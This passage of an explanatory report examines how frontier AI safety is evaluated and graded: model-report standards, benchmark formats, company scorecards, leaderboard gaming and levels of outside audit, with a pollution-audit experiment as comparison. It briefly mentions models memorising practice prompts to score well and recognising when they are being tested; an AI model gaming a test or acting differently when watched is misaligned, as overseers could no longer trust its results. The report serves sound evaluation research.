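No 2026 model report seems to have a published STREAM assessment, so it is hard to tell how many of the seven gaps remain. In 2025, Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed.

The broader evidence is less encouraging. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results from AI tests of all kinds. In 96.5% of the cases it examined, at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test was missing. Where a developer and an outside tester had both reported a result, the outside testers' reports contained 16.6% of the required settings and the developers' contained none. Some settings may appear in documents outside the database, and few of the results concern weapons. But the missing settings can matter a great deal. When several organisations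 reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in about half of cases.

McCaslin and colleagues thought it would be fairly easy to extend STREAM to hacking and automated AI research. Uplift studies need more new rules, because STREAM does not cover everything a trial with human participants should report. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) fills part of this gap, drawing on medicine, economics and psychology.

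### How one virology test hid an improvement

All three companies used SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, in which a model has to work out what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), the test has 322 questions written by virologists with doctorates. OpenAI gave o3 an early version with slightly different questions and asked it to pick a single correct answer to each. It scored 59%, the same as OpenAI's earlier model, o1.

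SecureBio recommends a harder format, in which the model has to identify every correct answer. When SecureBio used that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so o3 got about a quarter more questions right. But a reader of OpenAI's report would think that o3 was no better at virology than o1.

The harder format can reveal differences that the easier one hides, because a model needs to be sure of only one option to pick a single answer. To find every correct answer, it has to judge each option. Suppose that each question has five options and that a model judges each one independently. If it is right about 80% of the options, it gets all five right on about 33% of the questions. If a newer model is right about 85% of the options, its score rises to 44%. (These figures are invented.)

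Reed and colleagues suggest that the single-answer format may have reached its ceiling. A ceiling of 59% would be low, but scores on other biology tests have also levelled off well below 100%, probably because some of the questions contain errors. Chance could also explain part of the tie. With about 322 questions, the difference between two scores near 59% has a margin of error of seven or eight percentage points, so o3 could be several points better than o1 and still get the same score.

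None of this suggests that OpenAI chose the format to mislead anyone. It stated which format it had used, and SecureBio published its recommended method only after the o3 report. The easier format also gave o3 a higher score, 59% instead of 44%, whereas a company trying to make its model look harmless would want a lower one. For another test, ProtocolQA, OpenAI replaced multiple choice with a harder open-ended format and clearly explained the change.

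Companies now know that the format matters, so one could try both and publish whichever result suited it. A company that wanted to show that its new model was no more dangerous than the last would prefer the single-answer format, and one that wanted a low score would prefer the other. STREAM requires a company to name the format and explain any departure from the designers' method. Readers would then know to be careful, but they still wouldn't have the unpublished scores. The criterion on alternative test conditions mentions changes such as different safeguards or tools, and a company could argue that answer format is not among them. Announcing the format before running the test would be safer.

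The human experts took the test in its harder format, so a model's single-answer score can't fairly be compared with theirs. Reed and colleagues make this comparison in their chart of Gemini 2.5 Pro's results, although they point out the mismatch in the caption.

### Other ways to mislead with true numbers

| What the company does | What STREAM requires | What readers still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
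| Leaves the safeguards on during the test | The safeguards in use and any attempts to get around them | Whether a determined attacker would do better |
| Prompts the model poorly | The prompts, tools and computing limits | Whether better prompting would raise the score |
| Tests an earlier version of the model without saying so | The version, and an estimate of how it differs from the released one | Whether the estimate is right |
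| Gives no human scores | Human scores, or a reason for leaving them out and another comparison | Whether the comparison is a fair one |
| Draws a conclusion that no result would overturn | The results that would have changed the conclusion | Whether the company would really have changed it |
| Leaves out a whole test | Nothing specific | That the test exists |

Safeguards can greatly lower a score. Suppose Alder's model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and refuses 30. Alder can truthfully report 60%, but the model was right on 86% of the questions it answered. STREAM asks companies to disclose how much refusals affected the result, for example by counting the refused questions. Testing a version without safeguards would be more informative, but training a model to stop refusing can also make it less capable. In two of OpenAI's chemical and biological tests of o1, the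 version with safeguards scored higher. McCaslin and colleagues therefore recommend testing both versions.

Prompting is harder to standardise, because the wording that works best for one model may not suit another. McCaslin and colleagues cite evidence that techniques such as step-by-step reasoning or access to tools can each raise a model's score enough to rival a much larger model's. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten governments' AI institutes, tells testers to grade every model's answers in the same way. It allows different prompts when the aim is to find each model's best performance. Allowing them is right for tests of dangerous abilities, since attackers will look for the best prompts too, but a gap between two companies' scores may then partly reflect how hard each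 company tried to raise its model's score. The network asks testers to record every change they make to a test and its effect, which would let readers compare the effort.

Companies that leave out human scores often compare a new model with their previous one. Google DeepMind did this in its Gemini 2.5 Pro report, where the model looked somewhat better than older Gemini models on each of six tests. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, Gemini 2.5 Pro was ahead on three tests and plausibly level on the other three, although the formats did not match on the virology test. If every report compares a model only with the one before it, models can pass human experts in small steps without any single report looking alarming.

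Human scores can mislead too. Experts who are rushed or badly paid may do poorly, making the model look more dangerous than it is. A company could also make its model look weak by recruiting unusually good experts. *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, a review of 115 comparisons between people and models, concludes that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor documented well enough to measure the difference reliably. Answering STREAM's questions about recruitment, pay and time would help with the documentation.

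The most serious gap in the three 2025 reports was that none stated what would have changed its conclusion. Suppose Alder runs five tests, its model passes the warning level on three, and Alder concludes that the overall risk is low. If Alder never said how many warnings would be too many, it could conclude the same after four or five. Anthropic published a warning level for each test but did not explain how it combined the results into a judgement. As an example of good practice, McCaslin and colleagues describe a company that names five possible warning signs, says that any three would raise the risk level, and gives this rule to two government institutes before testing begins.

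Reed and colleagues accept that companies may have good reasons to weigh all the evidence together rather than follow a fixed rule. They ask only for an indicative list, which the company can revise openly. That seems a fair compromise, because a company that departs from its list has to explain why.

STREAM is weakest on tests that do not appear in the report. It grades only the tests a company describes, so a company can leave out an embarrassing one, or never run it, without losing credit. For full credit, a company must mention other important evidence behind its conclusion, but outsiders can't know what it left out. The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes that Anthropic's evaluations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 concentrated on biology and did not cover chemical risks. Anthropic could have earned full STREAM credit for how it reported every biological test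 without giving readers any information about chemical weapons.

Several other criteria apply only "where applicable", such as the requirement to mention problems with the human participants' motivation. McCaslin and colleagues admit that outsiders often can't tell when a company ignores one of these, and its score may not suffer. STREAM also has no specific question about whether the model had seen the test during training or recognised that it was being tested. Reuel and colleagues propose a reporting scheme that covers both.

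### Three tiers of disclosure

Under STREAM, a detail that an outside body has vouched for earns as much credit as a published one. In their three-tier scheme for papers at the NeurIPS conference, Vishwarupe and colleagues instead tie the strength of a claim to outsiders' access to the evidence:

| Tier | Who can check the evidence | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | The full conclusion |
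| Controlled | A confidential panel or approved auditors, while the public gets a summary and the reasons for secrecy | A strong conclusion with stated qualifications |
| Restricted | Nobody outside the company | Background only, not a claim that a model is below a threshold or safe to release |

A hypothetical paper makes one claim in each tier. The public claim is that a model refuses more requests on an open test after extra training. The controlled claim is that the model stays below a weapons threshold on 2,400 secret prompts. The restricted claim is that 90 days of use have produced no sign of escalating incidents. The paper may mention this record as context but can't use it to justify a release.

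The imaginary panel accepts the weapons claim with three caveats. One is that the model grading the answers disagreed with most human graders on about 8% of a sample, and the comparison with the threshold did not allow for this error. Such an error could put a tested model close to the threshold on the wrong side of it, and a statement that some institute had seen the prompts would not have revealed the problem.

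Authors could game the choice of tier. Alder might describe harmless test questions as hazardous so that only a few people bound to secrecy could criticise them. It could also publish dangerous material to make the strongest claim. Vishwarupe and colleagues would have ordinary reviewers check that each tier fits the wording of the claim, and would let the panel move evidence that did not need protection to the public tier. Penalties would range from a request for revisions to rejection of the paper. The conference would decide which institution hosts each review, so that authors could not look for a lenient panel.

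These checks would work best when the panel sees the evidence, but the trial version would handle at most five papers per conference, at 40 to 60 hours of work each. Ordinary reviewers would have to judge most claims of secrecy from the authors' description of the material, so authors could often easily exaggerate the danger.

The tiers would also apply only to papers that companies submit to the conference. Vishwarupe and colleagues expect companies to accept the rules because peer review gives their work a legitimacy that self-published work lacks. That may be true of research papers, but companies usually announce that a model is below a threshold in their own model reports. A developer could remove a restricted claim from its paper and use it in its model report to justify release.

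## Grades from outside: scorecards, indexes and benchmark ratings

Few customers or journalists have time to compare the safety policies and model reports of a dozen companies, so several organisations publish grades. The research group SaferAI grades what companies promise in their frontier safety frameworks, and a team of university researchers grades how much companies disclose. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stronger controls on AI, grades how companies behave. MLCommons, an industry association that runs AI benchmarks, grades the answers that models give.

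### Grading the promises

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of twelve companies for SaferAI. Their 65 criteria adapt practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and fall into four groups: finding risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governing the company's decisions about them. The researchers weighted the groups equally, and the criteria within each group by how important they thought each one was. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it never mentions, 10% if it barely mentions it, 50% if it covers it moderately well and 100% if nothing could be better, with a few steps in between. Phrases such as "we may consider" score lower than firm commitments.

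Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI (33%), the Emirati company G42 (24%), Meta (21%) and Google DeepMind (20%). The other seven got 18% or less, and Cohere came last with 8%. The scores are low partly because the criteria describe what older industries took decades to develop. A fairer comparison may be with the 54% that a company would get if it copied the best existing framework for each criterion.

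OpenAI's marks for defining how much risk it will accept show how the percentages are determined. Stelling and colleagues want each company to state a limit, such as a less than 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in damage.

| What the framework should do | OpenAI's mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the limit in words | 50% | It defines severe harm and describes disastrous scenarios, but doesn't say that these are its limit |
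| Attach probabilities to the scenarios | 10% | It gives rough amounts of harm but no probabilities |
| Express the limit as severity times probability | 0% | It doesn't |
| Consult the public or regulators on the limit | 0% | It mentions no consultation |
| Justify any departure from other industries' limits | 0% | It makes no comparison |

The top three rows count equally and average 20%. They make up 80% of the mark for risk tolerance, and the bottom two rows, which average zero, make up the rest. So OpenAI gets 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 0% = 16%.

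OpenAI scored 16% on risk tolerance, which makes up 35% of the mark for risk analysis. It scored 34% on the warning signs and safeguards that put the risk limit into practice, which make up the other 65%. Its mark for risk analysis is therefore 0.35 × 16% + 0.65 × 34%, or about 28%. Its marks for the other three groups are 32%, 38% and 35%, and the average of all four is 33%.

A single mark can change which company ranks first. OpenAI got 50% for explaining why it leaves some risks out of its framework, a criterion worth 5% of the total. The next mark up, 75%, would have raised its total by 1.25 points, enough to pass Anthropic. The paper accepts that reasonable graders could disagree about such marks, and it publishes the reasons and quotations behind all 780 so that readers can check them. The order of the top two therefore means little, but no single mark could close the gap between 34%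 and 8%.

Grades for documents also go out of date. Anthropic earned its 34% with version 2.2 of its policy, before version 3 removed the company's commitments to pause unilaterally.

Stelling and colleagues checked whether a framework contains a commitment, and they say their method can't detect a badly designed one. A company could set a capability threshold too high to catch any dangerous model and still score well for having a threshold. It could also score well and then ignore its framework. They report that xAI released Grok 4 without a model report, although its framework promised to share test results.

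### Grading disclosure

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each measuring whether the company has published a particular piece of information. Thirty-four indicators cover the data, computing power and other resources used to build the company's main model; 30 cover the model itself, including its tests and safeguards; and 36 cover how people use it.

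Each indicator is worth one point, so topics with more indicators count for more in the total. Twelve indicators cover how the company acquired its training data, and five cover the model's risks. A company earns the same point for publishing the water consumption of its final training run as for publishing its danger thresholds.

In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41. That fall overstates the change in companies' behaviour, because the index used new indicators in 2025 and made several old ones harder to satisfy. Some companies did disclose less, though. AI21 Labs published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

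Wan and colleagues asked companies to submit their own transparency reports and discussed possible improvements with them. For six companies, including Anthropic and xAI, the team had to collect the information itself. Companies that wrote their own reports and engaged more with the team scored considerably higher, so a score partly reflects how much effort a company put into the process.

### Grading conduct

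The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades companies in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for keeping control of AI far more capable than today's), governance, and information sharing. The institute collects public evidence and sends the companies a questionnaire. A panel of outside experts then gives each company a letter grade in each domain, and the overall grade is the average.

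In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and Meta and xAI a D. No company got higher than a D for existential safety.

A panel can catch what a checklist would miss, such as a safety team that exists but has no influence. But a C+ is harder to trace to particular facts than OpenAI's 16% for risk tolerance. Two experts can read the same evidence and give different grades because one expects more.

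### Grading a model's answers

MLCommons tests the models themselves. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILUMINATE*, describe a benchmark that sends a chatbot prompts meant to draw out dangerous, illegal or otherwise undesirable answers. The prompts cover twelve hazards:

| Group | Hazards |
|---|---|
| Physical | Violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, indiscriminate weapons |
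| Non-physical | Nonviolent crimes, hate, privacy, defamation, intellectual property |
| Contextual (harmful in some settings only) | Sexual content, specialised advice on subjects such as health and law |

Several language models trained for the purpose judge whether each answer breaks the benchmark's rules, and people check a small share of their verdicts. MLCommons then compares the share of violating answers with that of a reference system built from small, freely available models:

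| Grade | Violating answers |
|---|---|
| Excellent | Fewer than 0.1% of all answers |
| Very good | Less than half the reference rate |
| Good | Half to one and a half times the reference rate |
| Fair | One and a half to three times the reference rate |
| Poor | More than three times the reference rate |

If the reference system gives violating answers to 1% of prompts and Alder's model to 0.4%, Alder's model is rated "very good". If MLCommons later adopts a better reference system with a 0.5% rate, the same model is rated "good". Changing the reference makes sense if the aim is to raise expectations as the technology improves, but a buyer can't compare grades from different years without knowing the reference rates.

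In the first results, from December 2024, no model was rated excellent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was rated very good, GPT-4o good and Mistral Large fair. All of these models are now old.

MLCommons publishes some prompts for practice but keeps the official ones secret. A developer that trains its model to refuse the practice prompts gains little unless the model also learns to refuse similar requests. A much better result on the practice prompts than on the secret ones would suggest that the model had memorised the practice prompts. A company that runs its model on its own servers receives the secret prompts during the test, so the protection works only if the company promises not to retain them and keeps that promise.

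The benchmark also has gaps that better secrecy would not fix. Version 1.0 tests only in English and only one question and answer at a time, so it misses harmful requests that users build up to over a long conversation. It counts only violating answers, so a chatbot that refused everything, including harmless questions about medicine, would be rated excellent.

### Private tests and published winners

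Secret questions don't help if a company can take the test many times and publish only its best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found companies doing this on Chatbot Arena, the site where users vote between two anonymous models. Arena let some developers test several versions of a model privately before choosing which to release. Meta tested 27 versions in the months before it released Llama 4.

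Chance alone makes the best of 27 results look good. If all 27 versions are equally good and luck shifts each score with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best score will on average be about 20 points above the true level. A rival that tested only one version would get no such boost on average. When Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a model, the copies got different scores.

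Companies whose models appeared in more votes also received more data about what Arena's users ask and prefer. The researchers estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 models with freely downloadable weights together received about 30%. When they included such data in a model's training, the share of comparisons it won on a test resembling Arena rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

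Arena's operators disputed parts of the study, and some objections to private testing are weaker than they look. Trying several versions and releasing the best is ordinary product development, and part of the winning version's lead may be real. If the released model then collects new votes, the part of its lead that came from luck will shrink, but not the part that came from training on Arena's own data.

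Safety grades have the same weakness, especially near a boundary. Suppose a model must give violating answers to less than 0.50% of 12,000 secret prompts to earn a "very good" grade, and Birch's model averages 0.52%. If its answers vary randomly between runs, it has roughly a one in three chance of passing on a single attempt and a nearly 90% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. A grader can prevent this by limiting the number of attempts or by publishing every result.

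### Why graders disagree

The three grades for companies give different pictures of the same four developers:

| Company | Framework study (Stelling and colleagues) | Transparency Index (Wan and colleagues) | AI Safety Index (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 46 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 41 (as Google) | C |
| Meta | 21% | 31 | D |

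Investors know from commercial sustainability ratings that raters can disagree about the same company. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022), in *Aggregate Confusion*, compared six large raters and found that correlations between their scores for the same companies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54. Credit ratings, by contrast, have correlations above 0.9.

They then asked where the disagreement came from. They sorted the raters' 709 indicators into 64 common categories, such as water use and labour practices, and estimated how much weight each rater gave each category. This let them separate three causes:

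| Cause | Meaning | Share of the disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Raters judge the same category with different indicators | 56% |
| Scope | Raters include different categories | 38% |
| Weights | Raters give the same category different importance | 6% |

Weights mattered least, although people often argue about them. Two raters who both cover labour practices may disagree because one counts staff turnover and the other counts lawsuits.

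The same three causes could explain the conflicting ratings of Meta and Google DeepMind. Meta scores one point higher than Google DeepMind in the framework study, but a full letter grade lower in the AI Safety Index. AI Lab Watch, another scorecard, gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

Weights could explain the one-point difference in the framework study. Google DeepMind scored higher than Meta on reducing risks (27% against 20%), so it would be slightly ahead overall if that group counted for 40% instead of 25%. But that is its largest lead in any of the four groups, so no choice of group weights could put it more than seven points ahead overall, which is less than half of its lead on AI Lab Watch.

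The grades also differ because the scorecards differ in scope. Stelling and colleagues assessed only the frameworks, while the other two scorecards also cover areas such as safety research and model reports. A company that does a lot of safety research but publishes a vague policy will score better on those two than in the framework study.

Scorecards that cover the same ground can reach different results because their methods differ. The AI Safety Index also grades safety frameworks, but its experts judge each framework as a whole, while Stelling and colleagues grade it criterion by criterion. They gave Meta marks for publishing threat scenarios and promising to monitor models after release, and marked Google DeepMind down for phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". An expert judging the same two frameworks as a whole could prefer Google DeepMind's because they think the company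 takes these risks more seriously.

Berg and colleagues also found that a rater who thought well of a company in one category tended to score it higher in others. People who grade AI companies could easily do the same, since a few people often judge everything about a company. In the framework study, one researcher gave the initial marks in three of the four groups, though others then reviewed them.

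Some graders also have ties to the companies they grade. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third in SaferAI's study. One of the Transparency Index's lead authors joined Google in October 2025, after the team had finalized the scores. Employees of Google, Meta and NVIDIA helped design AILuminate. Each group discloses its ties, and help from industry can make a test more practical and easier for companies to accept. But the ties are still a good reason to prefer graders who publish their reasoning in full.

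The grades measure different things, so averaging them into one would make them less useful. Someone choosing a chatbot for a school should look at AILuminate's results on self-harm and sexual content, while a regulator who wants to know what a company has promised should start with the framework study.

### Raising a grade without becoming safer

A company can raise the grade for its promises by wording them to fit the rubric. Stelling and colleagues publish suggestions for improvement on every criterion, which help sincere and insincere companies equally. If OpenAI added a few sentences giving a maximum probability and amount of harm for each risk, and earned full marks in the top three rows of the earlier table, its mark for risk tolerance would rise from 16% to 80%. Its total would rise from 33% to about 39%, well ahead of Anthropic. The limits could be absurdly high, because the criteria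 don't assess whether they are good ones.

A bad written limit is still better than none, since critics can attack a number more easily than the word "acceptable". The marks would be more misleading if the company never used the limit in its decisions. This may be a bigger problem among smaller developers. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best mark went to a company outside the five the study counts as leading in model capabilities. The study suggests such companies may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to keep them.

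A company can game a disclosure grade in a similar way, by publishing more text that reveals nothing new. If companies get credit for listing the risks they considered, Alder can copy a standard list from the research literature. Stricter wording helps. For credit on the Transparency Index, a company must now disclose the five largest sources of several kinds of training data, and the code and prompts an outsider would need to repeat a risk test. It must also say whether it measured how far its training data overlaps with its test questions, and no company gave an adequate answer on this.

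Companies can also quote only the grades they like. OpenAI could truthfully advertise that it came second of twelve for its safety framework and leave out its below-average score for transparency. IBM could advertise its score of 95 under the label "responsible AI", and many readers would take it for a safety grade. Graders could make this harder by requiring anyone who uses a grade to state what it covers, when it was given, and which version of the document or model was graded.

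### Do grades change what companies do?

The best evidence that outside grades change what companies do comes from the early years of the Transparency Index. The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024. Fourteen companies submitted reports for the second edition, and each disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators. Several revealed how much computing power they had used for training. New disclosures earned AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer about half of their points. Some companies also set up internal processes for preparing the reports.

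Part of the rise came about because the researchers began inviting companies to submit reports instead of searching for the information themselves. But the companies published the new information because the researchers asked for it, and a public grade is meant to prompt that kind of disclosure. The index may also have affected legislation, since Wan and colleagues say it informed the transparency rules in the EU's AI Act.

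The effect was uneven, though, and some of it didn't last. Between the first two editions, AI21 Labs gained 50 points and OpenAI gained one. In 2025 several important companies did not submit a report. Under the stricter indicators, Meta lost 29 points and OpenAI lost 14, each more than Google, Anthropic or Amazon lost.

The record for safety frameworks is also mixed. xAI and Google DeepMind both revised theirs while Stelling and colleagues were grading them, and both lost marks because some of the new wording was weaker. Google DeepMind's earlier version, for example, named three internal bodies that oversaw the framework, and the revised version refers instead to an "appropriate governance function".

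Wan and colleagues found that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle of their 2025 ranking. They suggest that large developers want to avoid an embarrassing score but have little reason to earn an excellent one. The top three, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses. Business customers can demand information before they sign a contract, which may lead these companies to disclose more than they would for a ranking alone.

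## Levels of audit: how far an outside check can be trusted

Most outside graders read published documents or question models through a public interface. An auditor who can see internal records and interview staff can check much more, but developers often describe both kinds of check as "independent testing". Suppose Alder gives a small firm two weeks with its model over an ordinary online connection, while Birch lets a team spend five months reading test logs, questioning staff and repeating Birch's experiments. If neither team finds serious problems, both companies can truthfully announce that independent experts tested their model and found none.

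*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for classifying outside checks. Every audit report would state its level, so that readers know how much work supports the conclusion.

| Level | Time | What the auditors can use | A conclusion it could support | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through an interface, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents; a few key staff | The auditors found no sign that the model reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that take skill to draw out; any deliberate concealment |
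| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months at least | The model without any safeguards; samples of training and test logs; records of decisions and computing use; staff from several departments | The company's tests gave the same results when repeated, and it followed its own release procedure | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | Every model, system and decision, with automatic monitoring | The company has done no undisclosed training above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion among several parties |
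| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware inspections and unannounced visits by several separate teams | The company kept to an agreed restriction, even if it was trying to cheat | Completely new ways to evade detection |

The levels differ mainly in how far the auditors trust the company. At AAL-1 they take most of its statements at face value. At AAL-2 they rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves, but still assume that their samples are representative and that nobody is actively deceiving them. At AAL-3 they look for deception, and AAL-4 is for situations where they have to expect it, such as checking a safety agreement between the United States and China.

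Suppose Alder has secretly trained a second, more dangerous model. An AAL-1 audit of its public model would not find the secret one, and an AAL-2 audit probably wouldn't either. AAL-3 auditors would add up the computing time used by every project Alder had declared. If those projects accounted for only 85 of the 100 units Alder's chips had delivered, the auditors would ask what happened to the other 15.

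A high level means readers can be confident in the audit's conclusion, which may be that the company's safeguards are very poor. If Alder advertises an "AAL-2 audit", customers learn how thorough the audit was but not what the auditors found.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for developers of the most capable models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they described AAL-1 as the best level achieved in current practice, although some other industries would not call so limited a check an audit. They expected AAL-2 to become practical by mid-2026, given some investment. They thought AAL-3 was very difficult at best and AAL-4 was not yet feasible.

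### The level of a real test

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in 2026. SecureBio says publicly that it asks for model versions without safeguards, which fits AAL-1, the level at which auditors can switch off a model's safety filters.

An AAL-2 audit would have to examine OpenAI as well as its model. The auditors would repeat a sample of OpenAI's own tests, read the records of the decision to release the model, and ask staff in several departments whether the company had followed its rules. They would also check that customers received the same model the auditors had tested. SecureBio's practices concern what a model can do, so its test would reach AAL-2 only if OpenAI had given SecureBio much wider access than those practices describe.

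Even a perfect test of a finished model would miss some dangers, such as the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during OpenAI's own testing. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including its unreleased models, its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. They warn against *abstraction errors*, in which people mistake a sound finding about one part of a company for a finding about all of it.

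### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

More access does not help much if the auditor has a reason to be lenient with the company. Developers usually choose their own testers and decide what the testers may see. A tester who writes a harsh report may lose the next contract or access to the next model, and losing access matters even to a non-profit that charges nothing.

The best evidence on this problem comes from factory pollution audits. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Since 1996 the state had required highly polluting plants to hire an outside auditor, who visited three times a year and reported readings to the regulator. The rules were sensible. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a fresh certificate every two years, no firm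 could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could ban auditors who filed false reports.

The sample contained 473 plants, and the researchers randomly chose about half of them for a different arrangement:

| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, about 24,000 rupees on average | A common fund, 45,000 rupees on average |
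| Checks on the auditor | Very few | Engineers repeated 20% of the readings on unannounced visits |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, higher fees for auditors whose readings were closer to the engineers' |

An honest audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. Auditors who charged 24,000 rupees could hardly have taken all the required measurements.

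To check the ordinary audits, the researchers also sent engineers to some of the plants that had chosen their own auditors. The auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the legal limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found that only 41% did. A suspiciously large share of the auditors' readings, about 73%, fell just below the limit, at between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings.

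Across all the pollutants, ordinary audits overstated the share of readings within the limit by 29 percentage points. The reform cut this to about 5 points. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants where the researchers had assigned them. So the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

About six months after the last audits, plants with reformed audits also polluted less than the comparison group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit rose by only about 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group also account for part of the average effect, which falls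 to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers cap the most extreme readings.

The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. When its inspectors found a plant slightly over the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10% of cases. For plants at more than ten times the limit, it did so in over 70%. Accurate reports therefore gave the worst polluters a much stronger reason to clean up than they gave plants just over the limit.

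Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the assigned plants when the accuracy payments began, which suggests the payments helped, but the researchers had not randomised that part. They also warn that their results may not apply to other industries, and that the effects might have faded after two years if the engineers had begun colluding with the auditors.

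### What carries over to AI

The most useful lesson for AI is that qualifications, rotation and the threat of a ban did not make auditors honest while the plants in Gujarat chose and paid them. AI companies differ from those plants, and a well-known research organisation has more reputation to lose than a cheap local audit firm. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation works better in markets with few auditors, but point out that it did not keep American financial reporting reliable where regulators failed to supervise it.

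Repeat checks would be harder to copy in AI audits. Two engineers who measure the same chimney should get similar numbers, so a large gap suggests that one of them made a mistake or lied. But two honest experts can disagree about whether a model would help someone make a pathogen. If auditors earned a bonus for agreeing with a second team, they might report whatever they expected that team to say. Repeat checks would work better for narrow tasks, such as rerunning a sample of tests on a saved copy of the same model.

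Random assignment would also need changes. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, far more than the organisations that can examine an advanced AI model in depth. A random draw is of little use if only two teams qualify, and it should include only teams with the relevant expertise, so that virologists are not assigned to assess hacking. An AI auditor may also need months to learn how a company works, so assignments should last several years. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for financial auditors for the same reason.

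### The audit duty in Illinois

On 6 July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require outside audits of advanced AI developers. According to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), the law, SB 315, takes effect in January 2027, but the audits begin only in January 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California's law on advanced models, SB 53, nor New York's requires an independent audit.

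The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in an earlier version than the one the governor signed, covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Each company must hire an auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the law's rules on safety frameworks and whether its internal controls work. The auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. The report must describe the audit methods and any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it.

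This access to internal material is closer to AAL-2 than to AAL-1. But the text sets no minimum length for an audit and does not require auditors to test a model themselves. Depending on how careful the auditor is, an audit could involve months of repeating the company's experiments or only reading the files and interviewing a few managers.

The bill deals with part of the incentive problem by banning the auditor and the company from having a financial interest in each other, and by banning fees that depend on the result. But the company still chooses and pays the auditor, who can earn next year's fee by being easy to work with. Brundage and colleagues make the same criticism of rules that only ban payment by results. The bill also has no equivalent of Gujarat's repeat checks.

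The penalties may be too small to change much. DLA Piper gives the maximum as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a repeat. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the smallest the law covers, that is 0.2% and 0.6% of a year's sales. If AI companies respond as the factories did, accurate audits with fines of this size will not make them much safer. Publication could add pressure, since customers and investors will be able to read at least part of each report, whereas Gujarat's auditors reported only to the plant and the regulator.

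DLA Piper also describes two less advanced efforts. A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would have the government license and oversee audit organisations, and a new Virginia law requires officials to study a similar system. The risk of losing a licence gives auditors a reason to be honest, but under the federal draft developers would still hire them, and Gujarat's regulator could already ban dishonest auditors.

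Brundage and colleagues want an official body to inspect auditors, like the one the United States created for financial auditors after the Enron accounting scandal. For AAL-3, they would also require someone other than the audited company to pay for the audit. A scheme closer to the Gujarat reform would have developers pay into a common fund. The official body would then assign auditors from a qualified list and have a second team repeat some of their work.

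### How a company can game an audit

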